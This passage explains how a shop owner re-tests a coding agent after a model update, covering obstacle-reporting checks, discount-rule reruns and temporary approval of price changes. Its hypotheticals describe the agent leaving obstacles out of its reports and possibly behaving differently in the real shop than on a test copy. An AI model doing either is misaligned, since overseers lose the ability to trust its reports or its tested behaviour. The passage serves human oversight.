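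Interdependence helps with some of the four conditions more than others. A user who can see and redirect an agent's current work depends less on its past record and catches some errors before they do much damage. But predictability requires the agent to behave consistently. If a new version changes descriptions before prices, Lena may add her exception too late. Watching the agent also takes up time it was meant to save her. Designers therefore have to choose the few things worth showing, and a display built from the agent's own summary would hide whatever the summary leaves out.

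### When the agent gets a new model

Suppose Lena has used her coding agent for six months when its developer replaces the underlying model. What she learned about her shop, her backups and her own skills still applies, because the update hasn't changed them. But her expectations based on the old model's behavior are only guesses about how the new one will behave.

| What Lena expects | Does it survive the update? | What she does |
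|---|---|---|
| She can undo any change from last night's backup. | Yes, because the agent has no access to the backups. | She restores one page to make sure. |
| The agent can't reach the payment system. | Yes, if the update kept her settings. | She looks at the permissions. |
| She would notice a wrong discount but not a security flaw. | Yes, because this is about her own knowledge. | She keeps asking a specialist to review security. |
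| The agent applies discount rules correctly. | Unknown | She reruns old jobs and close variants of them. |
| The agent tells her what it couldn't do. | Unknown | She gives it jobs in which something is missing. |
| The agent asks before going beyond her request. | Unknown | She gives it vague instructions on a copy of the shop. |

She should test the agent's reporting first, because she will use its reports to judge much of its other work. She prepares eight small jobs on the copy of her shop, each with an obstacle such as a missing file or an expired password, and checks whether the agent mentions the obstacle. If the new model left out a third of all obstacles, it would still mention every obstacle in 44% of two-job tests, but in only 4% of eight-job tests.

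For the discount rules, Lena takes 12 past jobs whose correct prices she knows. Because Kelly and colleagues found that models can fail on close variants, she writes two variants of each job, perhaps with another currency or a sale that ends at midnight. If all 36 runs succeed, she has good evidence against a serious decline, but an agent that fails one job in 20 would still pass all 36 about 16% of the time. The three versions of each job are also likely to succeed or fail together, so they provide weaker evidence than 36 unrelated jobs would.

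Tests like these can't rule out a rare, expensive error, so Lena also limits the damage one could do. For the first two weeks, she goes back to approving each action that affects prices or customer data, but lets the agent edit product descriptions as before. After every change, she compares the new prices with past orders. Because she is now checking real work, this also helps if the agent behaves differently in the real shop than on the copy.

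Suppose the new model gets all 36 discount runs right but fails to report the obstacle in three of the eight reporting jobs. Lena keeps giving it discount jobs but adds a standing instruction to list every file it couldn't open and every step it skipped. She repeats the reporting test with eight new obstacles. If the agent mentions all of them, she can rely on its reports somewhat more, though she still checks that the supplier's file exists before asking for new prices. She adds the jobs that went wrong to the set for the next update.
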